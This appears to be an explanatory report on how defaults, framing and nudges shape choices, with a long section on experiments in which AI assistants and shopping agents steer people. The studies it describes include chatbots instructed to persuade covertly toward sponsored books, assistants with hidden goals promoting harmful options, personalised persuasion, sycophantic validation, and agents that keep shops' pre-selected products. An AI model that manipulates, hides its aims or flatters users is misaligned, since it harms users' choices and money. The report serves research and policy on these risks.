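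An assistant can frame the tariffs in the same way. Suppose a year of electricity costs €1,200 at the fixed price, and either €1,100 or €1,300 at the variable price, with equal chances. The assistant can compare both tariffs with the worst case and say that the fixed one is sure to save €100, while the variable one might save €200 or nothing. It can also compare them with the best case and say that the fixed one is sure to cost €100 extra, while the variable one might cost €200 extra or nothing extra. Both messages are true, but on Tversky and Kahneman's account the first should push households towards the fixed tariff and the second towards the variable one.

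The disease problem shows an unusually strong framing effect. Researchers often report effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. For yes-or-no choices, a standard conversion equates a *d* of 0.2 with raising take-up from 50% to about 60%, and a *d* of 0.5 with raising it to about 74%. The disease problem has a *d* of about 1.05. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a 1998 meta-analysis in which framing effects on risky choices averaged 0.31.

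### The dispute over the average nudge

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021), an influential meta-analysis, pooled more than 200 studies of all kinds of nudges, with over two million participants. It found an average effect size (*d*) of 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. An effect of that size would raise take-up from 50% to about 71%. The meta-analysis also estimated that around 15% of nudges would backfire.

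In the data Mertens and colleagues analyzed, small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which is a common sign of publication bias. A small trial reaches statistical significance only if its measured effect is large, and researchers are less likely to write up trials that found nothing. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the true average effect could be 0.31 if this bias was moderate and 0.08 if it was severe. They accepted that the real figure was probably below their headline estimate, but thought the data only partly supported the severe case.

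Two teams disagreed in the same journal in July 2022. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, combined many corrections for publication bias, giving most weight to those that best predicted the data. They estimated an average effect of 0.04, or 0.11 when they used only the most precise result from each study. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used three other corrections and got −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08.

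Maier and colleagues' title is easy to misread because their result for nudges overall was undecided. The data were about as likely if the average effect was zero as if it was not. For nudges that only provide information, such as labels, the data were 34 times as likely if the average effect was zero. For nudges that change the structure of the choice, which include defaults, the result was again undecided, with a corrected average effect of 0.12 or 0.23 depending on the method.

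Another objection is that none of these averages means much. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, looked up the most extreme studies in the collection. In the most successful food nudge, a cafeteria served 50% larger portions of pasta, and customers ate more (*d* = 3.08). Barbara Rolls, who worked on that study, said it involved no nudging. In the least successful, a restaurant menu listed its vegetarian dishes in a separate section, and fewer people chose them (*d* = −0.24). The average of the two effects is 1.42, which doesn't help someone planning either a menu or a portion size.

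Maier and colleagues answered in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*. They agreed that the interventions were very different, but pointed out that Mertens and colleagues had done the pooling. With hindsight, they said, they would have put "No Overall Evidence" in their title. But they defended averages as a check on flukes. One study in the collection reported that bedtime reminders had an enormous effect (*d* = 1.18) on the sleep of the 20 white teenagers it tested. Maier and colleagues reduced this estimate to 0.07 by taking account of the results of similar interventions. They calculated that only 21.5% of the effects in the collection were larger than 0.3 after correction.

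Both sides seem to have a point. The average poorly predicts the effect of any particular nudge, but someone who ignores it will believe too many studies like the one on bedtime reminders.

In September 2026, Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* revived the argument with the same data. About 91% of the measured effects are positive. The corrections that put the average near zero assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, which implies that many negative results went unpublished. The data would look much the same if most nudges had small positive effects and a few had large ones. The re-analysis dropped the bell-curve assumption and estimated an average effect of 0.37 for the positive results alone, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60.

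That last figure should be interpreted carefully because it averages only positive effects, so it has to be positive. If true effects followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the positive half would average 0.40. The re-analysis gives good reason to think that some nudges work, but a company can't know beforehand whether its own will.

### Newer and larger reviews

*Assessing nudge impact* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), in the *Journal of Behavioral Decision Making*, reviewed 14 meta-analyses covering more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million people. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias* (Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026), the average effect was 0.27 before correction for publication bias. One correction method gave 0.29 and another gave 0.004. In December 2025 the blogger Stehlík, in *Signal vs. Noise*, described a review with the same counts but mentioned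 only that the effect disappeared after correction.

Hu and colleagues concluded that nudges work modestly and unevenly, and warned that such corrections can go too far. They found no feature of the nudges or settings that reliably predicted success. Their evidence was also weak, since only three of the underlying reviews were preregistered. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) offers more hope of explaining the variation. It re-examines 123 randomised trials to look at how motivated people were to begin with and whether they swap one behaviour for another.

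A second 2025 review of reviews (Kaiser, Kloidt, Mata and Hertwig, listed in New Economics Papers, 2025) covers incentives as well as nudges. Its corrected average effect is 0.063, which is small but clearly above zero.

Much of the disagreement is about why small studies find bigger effects. Some corrections treat the whole pattern as bias. But researchers also tend to run small trials when an intervention is intensive, such as an in-person conversation, and those interventions may work better. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) re-analysed 144 estimates from field studies of households and individuals. Their main method strongly favoured an average effect of zero, but the evidence became inconclusive when they dropped the corrections that rely on the pattern in small studies. For the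 11 estimates from nudges, the evidence was inconclusive under both methods.

### Trials with nothing left in the drawer

A more direct way to avoid publication bias is to study trials from a complete set of records. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained such records from two American "nudge units", teams that run behavioural experiments for government agencies. They compared 126 of the units' trials, which involved over 23 million people, with 26 trials published in academic journals. The nudges in the journal trials raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, and those in the nudge units' trials raised it by 1.4.

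Selective publication explains most of this gap. The typical academic nudge was tested on 484 people, too few to detect an effect much below six points, while the typical government nudge was tested on about 10,000. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that academics write up and publish only about one in ten trials with no significant result. Correcting for this reduced the academic average to 3.2 points.

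A single study can greatly change the average of a collection as small as 26 papers. Data Colada, the blog of Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, points to one in which telling shoppers that organic and ordinary bananas cost the same raised the organic share from 25% to 76%. The researchers had not assigned shoppers to the comparison group at random. Without that paper, the academic average falls from 8.7 to 6.4 points.

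Most of the government trials changed the text of a letter or an email, so their figure is not an estimate for nudges in general either. An extra 1.4 percentage points is a good result for rewording a letter that was going out anyway. DellaVigna and Linos also left the one trial that changed a default out of their main analysis. There was only one because institutional constraints largely prevented the nudge units from changing defaults, whereas a software company can often change one by editing a setting.

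### What is known about defaults

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled studies with 73,675 participants that directly compared opt-out and opt-in designs. The average *d* was 0.68, and in the studies of yes-or-no choices, the opt-out default raised take-up by about 27 percentage points. Of the 58 results, 46 were significantly positive, ten were not significant and two were significantly negative.

Their checks found no sign that publication bias had inflated the average. One check suggested that studies with larger effects were missing, and that adding them would raise the average to 0.80. Simmons and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why such studies might be missing, which is that few researchers bother to run another experiment on something everyone already believes. Jachimowicz and colleagues warned that such checks are unreliable when results vary as much as these did.

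| Source | What it covers | Average *d* before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | Nudges of all kinds | 0.43 | 0.31 (moderate bias) or 0.08 (severe bias) |
| Maier and colleagues | Same data | 0.43 | 0.04 or 0.11 |
| Szaszi and colleagues | Same data | 0.43 | −0.01, 0.07 or 0.08 |
| Replication Index | Positive results in the same data | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Hu and colleagues, as told by Conti and colleagues | 14 meta-analyses of nudges | 0.27 | 0.29 or 0.004 |
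| Hardaker and colleagues | Climate interventions without incentives | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Jachimowicz and colleagues | Defaults only | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Szaszi and colleagues, who saw no reason to expect large and consistent effects from nudges, named defaults as an exception. Even without a meta-analysis, there is reason to expect defaults to have an effect, because they decide the outcome for people who ignore them, whereas a reminder or a label does nothing to people who ignore it. If some households never reply, changing the default must change what they get.

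The size of the default effect is much less certain than its existence. Nobody has assembled a complete record of default trials like the one DellaVigna and Linos found for letters and emails, so the 27-point estimate comes largely from published work and could be too high. Famous examples are also a poor guide to the size. Registered organ donors make up over 90% of the population in some opt-out countries and a small minority in some opt-in ones, but these countries differ in other ways besides the default on their forms.

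Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases than on other choices, and probably smaller effects on environmental choices. They speculate that people care less about which product they buy. If so, defaults would work well for an ordinary electricity tariff but might not for a green one.

The 44 points in the electricity example are therefore on the high side. If only 10% of the households were inattentive, the model would give 28 points, close to the published average. The company could find out which figure is closer by randomly assigning half of its customers to each default. Guessing would be unwise, since Jachimowicz and colleagues cite evidence that people who set defaults often misjudge how strongly they will work.

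## How strongly do AI systems steer choices, and does disclosure weaken the effect?

The trials of letters, menus and pension forms tested designs fixed in advance. An AI assistant can also argue for one option, adapt the argument to the person and answer objections. In the experiments of 2025 and 2026, this kind of persuasion influenced people much more than the order in which an assistant listed the options.

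### A bookshop with a persuasive assistant

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, built an online bookshop with 5,495 titles and asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one to receive afterwards. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others, and people who ignored the promotion would pick one about 20% of the time.

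Each participant used one of five versions of the shop:

- **Search placement:** An ordinary search page put sponsored books at the top without saying so.
- **Chat placement:** An AI assistant showed the sponsored books first but described every book neutrally.
- **Persuasion:** The assistant had instructions to talk people into choosing sponsored books.
- **Persuasion with labels:** The assistant had the same instructions, but participants got a warning that it would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
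- **Hidden persuasion:** The assistant had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

The assistant ran on one of five leading models (Qwen3, DeepSeek v3.2, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro), and the results did not differ significantly between them. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any steering and which books they thought the shop had promoted. The detection score in the table is the share of the books each participant named that were sponsored, averaged across participants, with a zero for anyone who noticed nothing.

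| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book once they knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Placement had very little effect. The result for search was statistically indistinguishable from chance, and moving the same promotion into a chat added only 4.4 points, which could also be due to chance. Telling the assistant to persuade added another 34 points. These figures don't show that ranking is harmless, because every version still displayed plenty of unsponsored books. The experiment did not test an assistant that leaves out a cheaper shop, as Meta's Muse reportedly may.

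In the transcripts, the assistant wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on the others, and it often linked the book to what the reader had said. It also attached warnings to the unsponsored books or gave them only a flat line or two. Playing down the alternatives predicted people's choices better than praising the sponsored books did, but the link may not be causal because the models chose their own tactics. The assistant rarely made claims up outright. Much of the steering therefore consisted of saying less about the other books, which is hard for a reader to notice and harder to complain about.

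Participants could swap their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between versions, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistant created genuine conviction. But the books cost $7.40 on average and about two-thirds of people still preferred the dollar, so most of them can't have cared much which book they had picked. People are probably easier to steer between things they barely want than between two electricity tariffs that differ by €100 a year.

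The experimenters then revealed which books the shop had sponsored and offered the swap again. In the three persuasion versions, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 points. About a third had kept it before the disclosure, so this is a net loss of roughly one in seven of that group. The rest kept their book knowing that the assistant might have talked them into it. Other experiments have tested how long the effects of AI persuasion last, but this one ended after a single session.

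### Harmful options, personal arguments and bad advice

In the bookshop, people lost little by following the assistant. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether assistants could also steer people towards harmful options. In the study, 233 participants considered imaginary problems, either purchases or emotional difficulties such as a conflict. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that the person didn't need. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an assistant. Some assistants were neutral, while others had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option.

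In an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of the financial cases with a manipulative assistant, compared with 28.3% with a neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, so the gap is either 33 points or 27.) In the emotional cases, the rates were 42.3% and 12.8%. Most participants still called the manipulative assistants helpful. A third group of assistants was also given established psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency, but they were no more effective than those with only a hidden goal. This matters for regulation because a company could get a model to steer people harmfully without asking it to use deceptive techniques.

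The sample was small and nobody stood to lose any money, so the exact percentages deserve less trust than the direction.

AI systems can also tailor arguments using information about a person, which is one reason Yeung called hypernudges powerful. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 American investors to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed, and a sensible investor could have ranked them in any order. GPT-5.4 then argued for a ranking the experimenters had chosen beforehand. For half of the participants, it tied each argument to facts such as their job, income, household and values, without changing the recommendation or the evidence.

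With personal arguments, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, up from 35.0%, and they moved further towards the AI's ranking. Adapting the AI's tone to a participant's personality, measured by questionnaire, had no reliable effect. People noticed the personal arguments and felt more influenced by them, but rated the AI as no more or less correct, likeable or trustworthy. A company relying on satisfaction surveys to detect undue influence would therefore have missed it here.

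The 24-point difference probably understates the effect of personalisation, because even the impersonal version had each participant's ranking of the companies and their reasons for it. However, personal arguments shifted participants' ratings of how likely they were to invest in each company no more than impersonal ones did. Rahman and colleagues also cite studies in which targeting political messages did not make them more persuasive. *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026) compares AI conversations with ordinary nudges more directly, in an experiment where people decided how much to contribute to a shared goal. Personalised AI conversations raised contributions most, followed by AI conversations without personal details, and then by fixed nudges.

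Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to ignore an assistant that keeps misleading them. Each participant discussed five questions about science, logic and probability with one assistant, which argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time.

People did learn when the experimenters revealed the right answer after each conversation. They then adopted a consistently helpful assistant's answer 67% of the time and a consistently wrong assistant's answer 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%. Feedback did not fully protect people, however. In one experiment, the last question was one the participant had felt unsure about, and 61% still adopted the answer of an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row. About 40% would have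 switched by chance.

Most consumer choices look more like the version without feedback. Someone who takes the variable tariff sees only what that tariff costs, and unless somebody works out what the fixed one would have cost, they would struggle to tell whether a year of advice was good or bad. Jones and colleagues found that even people who recognised that their assistant was unreliable could not tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

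### Why advice about a donation changed nothing

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) seems to contradict all of this. The researchers entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the question with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. They rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. On average, participants said they would give £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a human, and £30.40 after talking to nobody, but these differences were not significant.

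Unlike in the bookshop, nobody had told this AI what to argue for. The experimenters described the decision in its instructions and asked it to stay on topic. It tended to agree with users, affirming their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the experimenters put the question to the model without a user, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested giving £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. An adviser that adopts each person's view can sound convincing without changing the total donated.

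Participants may also have had clearer preferences than the readers in the bookshop did. The amount they planned to give before the conversation strongly predicted the amount they gave afterwards. Most people have some idea of how generous they want to be, but few start with a firm preference among thousands of novels.

Real money is a less convincing explanation for the null result. In an experiment reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI competed with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm to get people to give real money to charity. This AI did have a goal, and it won donations partly by giving people facts about what each gift would achieve. According to the same paper, an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, so a change in what people say after a chat is weak evidence about what they will do.

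The donation study was also too small to rule out a modest effect. Its results are consistent with the AI lowering the average gift by up to £10 or raising it by up to £1. A £10 reduction would matter a great deal to a charity if millions of people asked a chatbot before giving.

### Which disclosures weaken the effect?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI. In the week before that date, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether this knowledge protects people. They had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot instructed to persuade them to support it, using facts and evidence, without revealing this aim. Participants rated their support for the policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

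Support rose by 12.6 points without any disclosure and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. Nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it, but 98% or 99% of participants in every group had worked out that they were talking to an AI. Almost 30% of those who saw no label later remembered seeing one.

A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its aim. Their support rose by 6.3 points, about half as much. They also argued back more, found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stiffer penalties for it. Disclosure can therefore weaken the effect, but a company has an obvious reason not to volunteer this much detail.

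In the bookshop, the warning and the labels together reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, about a sixth of the increase that persuasion had produced over chat placement alone. The reduction was not statistically significant, and the published margins of error allow anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of one. The labelled version also ran two weeks later, with a separate group of people. Such labels probably help less than the disclosure in the policy experiment did, and may not help at all.

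The two results are harder to reconcile than they seem, because the bookshop's warning also revealed that the assistant would promote something. One difference is that the card in the policy experiment stated the chatbot's exact goal and how it would pursue it, while a "Sponsored" label is familiar and easy to skip. Much of the persuasion in the bookshop also came from lukewarm descriptions of the other books, and those descriptions had no label. When the experimenters later explained everything, participants who had seen the labels gave up their books at the same rate as those who had not, which suggests that they still learned a lot from the explanation.

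The topics also differed. A warning may prompt people to defend their political views, but they have little reason to defend an unsponsored novel.

Warnings about an AI's general tendencies seem to do little to weaken its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters its users and takes their side. Some saw a banner warning that the AI might validate them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less and thought it less objective than people who saw no banner, but they were about as sure that they were in the right and no more willing to make up with the other person. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a general warning may fail because people assume it applies to somebody else. Such a warning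 also doesn't help people decide which of the chatbot's sentences to discount.

Users may do better by changing how the assistant presents the options, which doesn't require the company to disclose anything. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) follows up an earlier test of 23 leading models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the operator's instructions gently encouraged it. The new study tested short requests that an ordinary user could add. The most effective reduced sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero in two from OpenAI. The request can be as simple as asking for a table, which makes it harder to play down the cheaper flights because every flight gets the same columns. However, the study measured what the models recommended, not what people bought, and an operator could respond by forbidding tables.

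### Do nudges work best in the dark?

The philosopher Luc Bovens had raised the same problem for ordinary nudges in 2009. He argued that most nudges are permissible only if people can see through them when they want to, but suspected they "work best in the dark". If so, anyone who sets defaults has to choose between being open and being effective. His suspicion about effectiveness, which is separate from the moral question, can be tested by comparing a nudge that people know about with one that they don't.

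*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 comparisons between disclosed and undisclosed nudges, from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. In a typical study, one group sees a default without explanation and another sees the same default with a message explaining it. Where researchers measured what people did, the disclosed nudges worked slightly better (*d* of about 0.12). Disclosure made no clear difference to how people felt about the nudge or whoever had set it.

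The small advantage of open nudges over covert ones is probably not real. Two corrections for publication bias reduced it to about zero, though a third raised it to 0.40. Some of the largest effects came from studies whose disclosure also asked participants to help the researchers. Open and covert nudges did not differ significantly when Bruns and colleagues looked only at studies that also had a group with no nudge. These studies are the most informative because they show how much effect each nudge had.

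So the evidence goes against Bovens, but only within narrow limits. Defaults account for 88% of the review's 117 comparisons. Only two comparisons came from the field, both about food, and the rest came from online or laboratory studies in which participants had little or nothing at stake. The review provides almost no evidence on rankings or framing, let alone a chatbot's arguments.

It isn't surprising that defaults survive disclosure. A household that keeps a tariff because switching takes an evening would still need that evening after reading an honest note about the default, and a household that never opens the message never sees the note. Some people may even follow a default more readily once they know why someone set it, because the explanation makes the implied recommendation explicit. Disclosure can weaken an argument, however, because an argument works only on people who are listening,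 and they can discount it once they learn who is paying for it.

The hidden version of the bookshop adds unexpected evidence against Bovens. When the assistant tried to conceal its steering, fewer people noticed it, but fewer also followed it. In that version, 40.7% chose a sponsored book, compared with 55.5% when the shop warned them and labelled the books. To stay unnoticed, the assistant had to tone down its sales talk and describe the other books more fairly. Open persuasion was therefore more profitable for the seller, at least in a single visit. Hidden persuasion still steered buyers much more strongly than plain placement did, and it was harder to detect than open persuasion.

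### When an agent meets somebody else's default

In all of these experiments, people viewed the screen themselves. When a personal AI agent does the shopping, the agent sees the shop's defaults and its user may see only the result. Whether the shop can still steer the user depends on how the agent responds to those defaults.

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 agents built on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to a simulated online grocery. Each agent chose one of two products in six categories, such as milk and pasta. In some runs the shop pre-selected one product of each pair, and in others it labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction. The experimenters varied which product was nudged, so agents would have picked the nudged product half the time if the nudge had no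 effect.

Agents kept the pre-selected product 92% of the time when they answered without step-by-step reasoning and 86% of the time when they reasoned at length. The size of the drop varied widely between models. For Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figure fell from 84% to 48%, which is no better for the shop than chance. Reasoning made agents slightly more likely to follow the satisfaction label, from 96% of the time to 98%. The label looks like evidence, but the shop wrote it, just as it set the default.

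Halimeh and colleagues report that the agents responded more strongly than the people in the original version of the experiment. By a rough calculation, if 92% of agents keep whichever product the shop selects, switching the default from one product to the other moves 84% of purchases. In the human studies that Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled, an opt-out default raised take-up by about 27 percentage points, although those studies involved very different choices.

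Cheaper agents may be even easier to steer. *Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with three "decision models", a new kind of AI that picks from a list of options without writing any text. These models kept the pre-selected product between 97.5% and 99.9% of the time. They finished the shopping trip in about six seconds for roughly a tenth of a cent, so companies have a good reason to use them.

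Both experiments have an important weakness. The agents had instructions to buy ingredients for a meal and choose whichever products they preferred, and their user had expressed no view. Keeping the shop's selection is reasonable when nobody cares which product is chosen. The results don't show that an agent would keep that selection if its user had asked for the cheapest milk.

But people often delegate decisions they haven't thought about. Suppose the 1,000 households use agents that don't reason step by step, give them no instructions about tariffs, and send them to a supplier that has pre-ticked the variable tariff. If the grocery result carried over, about 920 households would end up on the variable tariff, although 700 would have preferred the fixed one on reflection. The same default left 608 on the variable tariff in the earlier model, where people handled the renewal themselves.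 Asking each household to approve the contract would help only if the request also mentioned the fixed tariff.

Sellers have a reason to adapt to AI systems that choose products, and some may already be doing so. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, analysed more than six million product listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. They measured how much a listing's text helps to predict whether an AI would select the product. After the release of ChatGPT, this measure rose by more than 40% of the maximum possible increase. They found little or no change when they tested the same listings on people. Listings that were more informative to machines also tended to have more reviews, a rough sign of sales, but only after ChatGPT's release.

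This evidence is observational, and it doesn't show that sellers meant to influence AI systems, since they may have copied listings that sold well. It also doesn't show that the changes made AI systems more likely to buy, because a listing can also make a rejection easier to predict. But if a product description can change in ways that affect an agent and that people hardly notice, a disclosure aimed at people will miss those changes. Halimeh and colleagues propose that shops tag their defaults and popularity badges in machine-readable form so that an agent could discount them, but they did not test whether agents would do so.

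## How long do the effects last?

Most of the experiments on nudges and AI persuasion measured a choice once, soon after the attempt to influence it. How long the effect lasts depends on what happens next. Suppose the assistant makes the variable tariff the default for 1,000 households. Some may leave it over the years even though the default stays in place. Others may change their minds only after trying the fixed tariff. If the company stops steering its customers, they may go back to what they would have done otherwise. Research on pensions, search engines and energy use covers all of these situations for individuals, but not whether a whole group keeps to an arrangement.

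### American pensions and the people who catch up

Automatic enrolment in workplace pensions is probably the best-known success of nudging. Most earlier studies measured its effect only among employees who stayed with the firm. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) also counted those who left and what they did with their pension savings. They studied nine American firms that, between 2005 and 2011, began automatically enrolling new staff, automatically raising staff contributions each year, or both. The policies applied only to people hired after a certain date, so the researchers could compare 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

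For each employee, they worked out what constant share of pay would have produced the same pension savings, after subtracting any cash the employee took out on leaving. By this measure, the automatic policies raised saving by 0.6% of income. Extrapolating from the first year of employment, in the way the early research suggested, gave 2.6%. Choi and colleagues give four main reasons for the difference:

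1. Employees without the automatic policies caught up. They raised their own contributions over time, and most of the increases that the policies made automatically would have happened anyway.
2. Many employees refused the automatic increases. Across a larger set of 21 firms, 43% of staff accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Earlier research had put acceptance at about 85%.
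3. Many employees left early. At most of the firms, the employer's contributions fully belonged to employees only after several years of service, so people who left sooner lost some or all of that money.
4. People took cash when they left. On average, they withdrew 42% of their balance.

Job changes and cash withdrawals account for much of the gap, and both depend heavily on how American pensions work. At the four firms that introduced only automatic enrolment, catching up and lost employer contributions reduced the estimated effect by about a quarter. Withdrawals then removed more than half of what was left.

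Catching up matters more for other defaults, because it can shrink an effect even if nobody leaves the default. One of the firms enrolled people at 5% of pay, the highest starting rate among those four. At first, total contributions for its new staff exceeded those for staff hired earlier by 2.3% of pay. By the end of the first year, the gap was 0.6% of pay. More of the automatically enrolled staff were still saving something, so the default had probably also led some people to save less than they otherwise would have.

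Many of these employees also made active choices about their contributions. At the firms with only automatic enrolment, about half of those who stayed for five years changed their contribution rate at least twice after their first few months.

Nine firms is a small sample, and other employers have had better results. Among pension plans run by Vanguard, a large American investment company, 63% of employees accepted the first and second increases and 60% accepted the third. When Choi and colleagues recalculated their results with these higher rates, the effect was still only about 1% of income at the firms with automatic increases. In Britain, the minimum contribution rose from 2% of pay to 5% and then 8% without a significant rise in the number of people opting out. But with each increase, employees who opted out also gave up a larger employer contribution, so a financial incentive helped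 keep people enrolled.

### Why Swedish savers stayed put

Cronqvist, Thaler and Yu (2018) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *When Nudges Are Forever*. They studied every choice that 7.3 million Swedes made in a state pension scheme between 2000 and 2016, and concluded that the effects of nudging seemed to last "nearly two decades, if not forever".

Swedish workers had to pay into the scheme, but they could choose among more than 450 investment funds. Anyone who made no choice went into a cheap, globally diversified default fund. When the scheme opened, the government and the fund companies ran expensive advertising campaigns that urged people to choose for themselves, and 67% did. Chicago Booth's *Why Policy Makers Should Nudge More* reports that after the advertising faded, only 18% of new savers chose their own funds in 2001, and by 2016 about 99% accepted the default.

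Most people then kept whatever they started with. According to The Decision Lab's *How default retirement funds enact long-lasting financial changes*, 27.4% of the savers who began in the default later left it, while only 2.9% of those who chose their own funds moved into it. The second figure overstates how content the active choosers were, because they were not allowed to move into the default until 2009.

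Most savers kept their funds even when they had good reason to reconsider. In 2010, the government let the default fund borrow heavily to invest more, which made it much riskier. *The lasting impact of pension nudges* (2018) reports that only about 300 in every million savers moved out, although a fund almost identical to the old default was available. In January 2017, journalists published fraud allegations against Allra, a company whose funds 123,217 savers had actively chosen. In the following week, 1.4% of them sold. By mid-April, after Allra's auditor had reported the company to the authorities, 32% of the savers who had held its funds in January had sold.

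The Swedish and American results conflict less than they seem to. Choi and colleagues compared people who had a default with people who did not. Cronqvist and colleagues mostly counted how many people stayed where they were, and had no comparison group of Swedes without a default. Some of those savers would have picked a cheap global fund anyway, and others might have ended up in one eventually, so high retention alone doesn't show how much the default changed.

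The decisions also differed. An American employee sees the contribution leave her pay each month, has to deal with her pension when she changes jobs, and can often withdraw the money. The Swedish default determined only which fund held money that people had to save anyway, and hardly anything in daily life reminded them of it. Cronqvist and colleagues thought nudges "will have the longest life when people are on autopilot", but they warned against extending their result to nudges in general.

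An assistant that renews electricity contracts under a standing permission looks more like the Swedish case. The household pays a bill either way, and the bill does not show what the other tariff would have cost. A personal agent is convenient because its user can stop thinking about such things, so agents may lead people to stop making decisions that they used to make at least occasionally.

### What happened when Google users tried Bing

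People can stay with a default because they like it or because they haven't got around to leaving. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that helps to separate these reasons. In spring 2024, the researchers recruited 2,354 American desktop users, who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for two months. The final analysis covers the 1,461 who met all the conditions and kept the extension to the end. About 96% of them mainly used Google.

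The experimenters asked one group of Google users which search engine they wanted as their default and then showed them how to set it. Only 1.2% switched to Bing. On this evidence, Google's users use Google by choice, and the default hardly matters.

Another group could earn money by using Bing for two weeks. Of those offered $10, 58% switched. When the two weeks and the payments ended, the experimenters asked them to choose again, and 33% of those who had switched decided to stay with Bing. They differed from the group that was simply asked mainly in having used Bing. In a final survey, 66% of those who had decided to stay said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. So trying Bing may have changed some people's preferences as well as their knowledge.

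The experimenters offered a third group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% accepted. Nobody reminded them to change back. Among those who accepted, Bing's share of searches was 66% after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. When the experimenters surveyed people who were still using Bing, 38% said they wanted to keep using it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort.

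The 46% figure only partly reflects satisfaction. Some people had learned that they liked Bing, but a similar number were using it without having decided to keep it.

A comparison between the groups also suggests that neglect mattered. If the people who switched for two days had faced a fresh choice at the end, and 33% had picked Bing, as in the two-week group, neglect would account for the other 13 of the 46 percentage points, or more than a quarter. The true share is probably higher, because people in the two-week group had longer to get to like Bing, and those who agreed to use it for two weeks were probably keener on it to begin with. The figures are rough, since only about 110 people accepted the two-day offer. They were also paid survey-takers, who may be unusually willing to change a setting for $10.

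Trying the alternative did not always change minds. Among people who started with Bing, 18% of searches went to Google when the experimenters only asked them to choose a search engine, compared with 16% when the experimenters first paid them to use Google. These people seem to have already known what Google was like. Experience makes a difference when people have the wrong idea about the alternative, as many Google users did about Bing.

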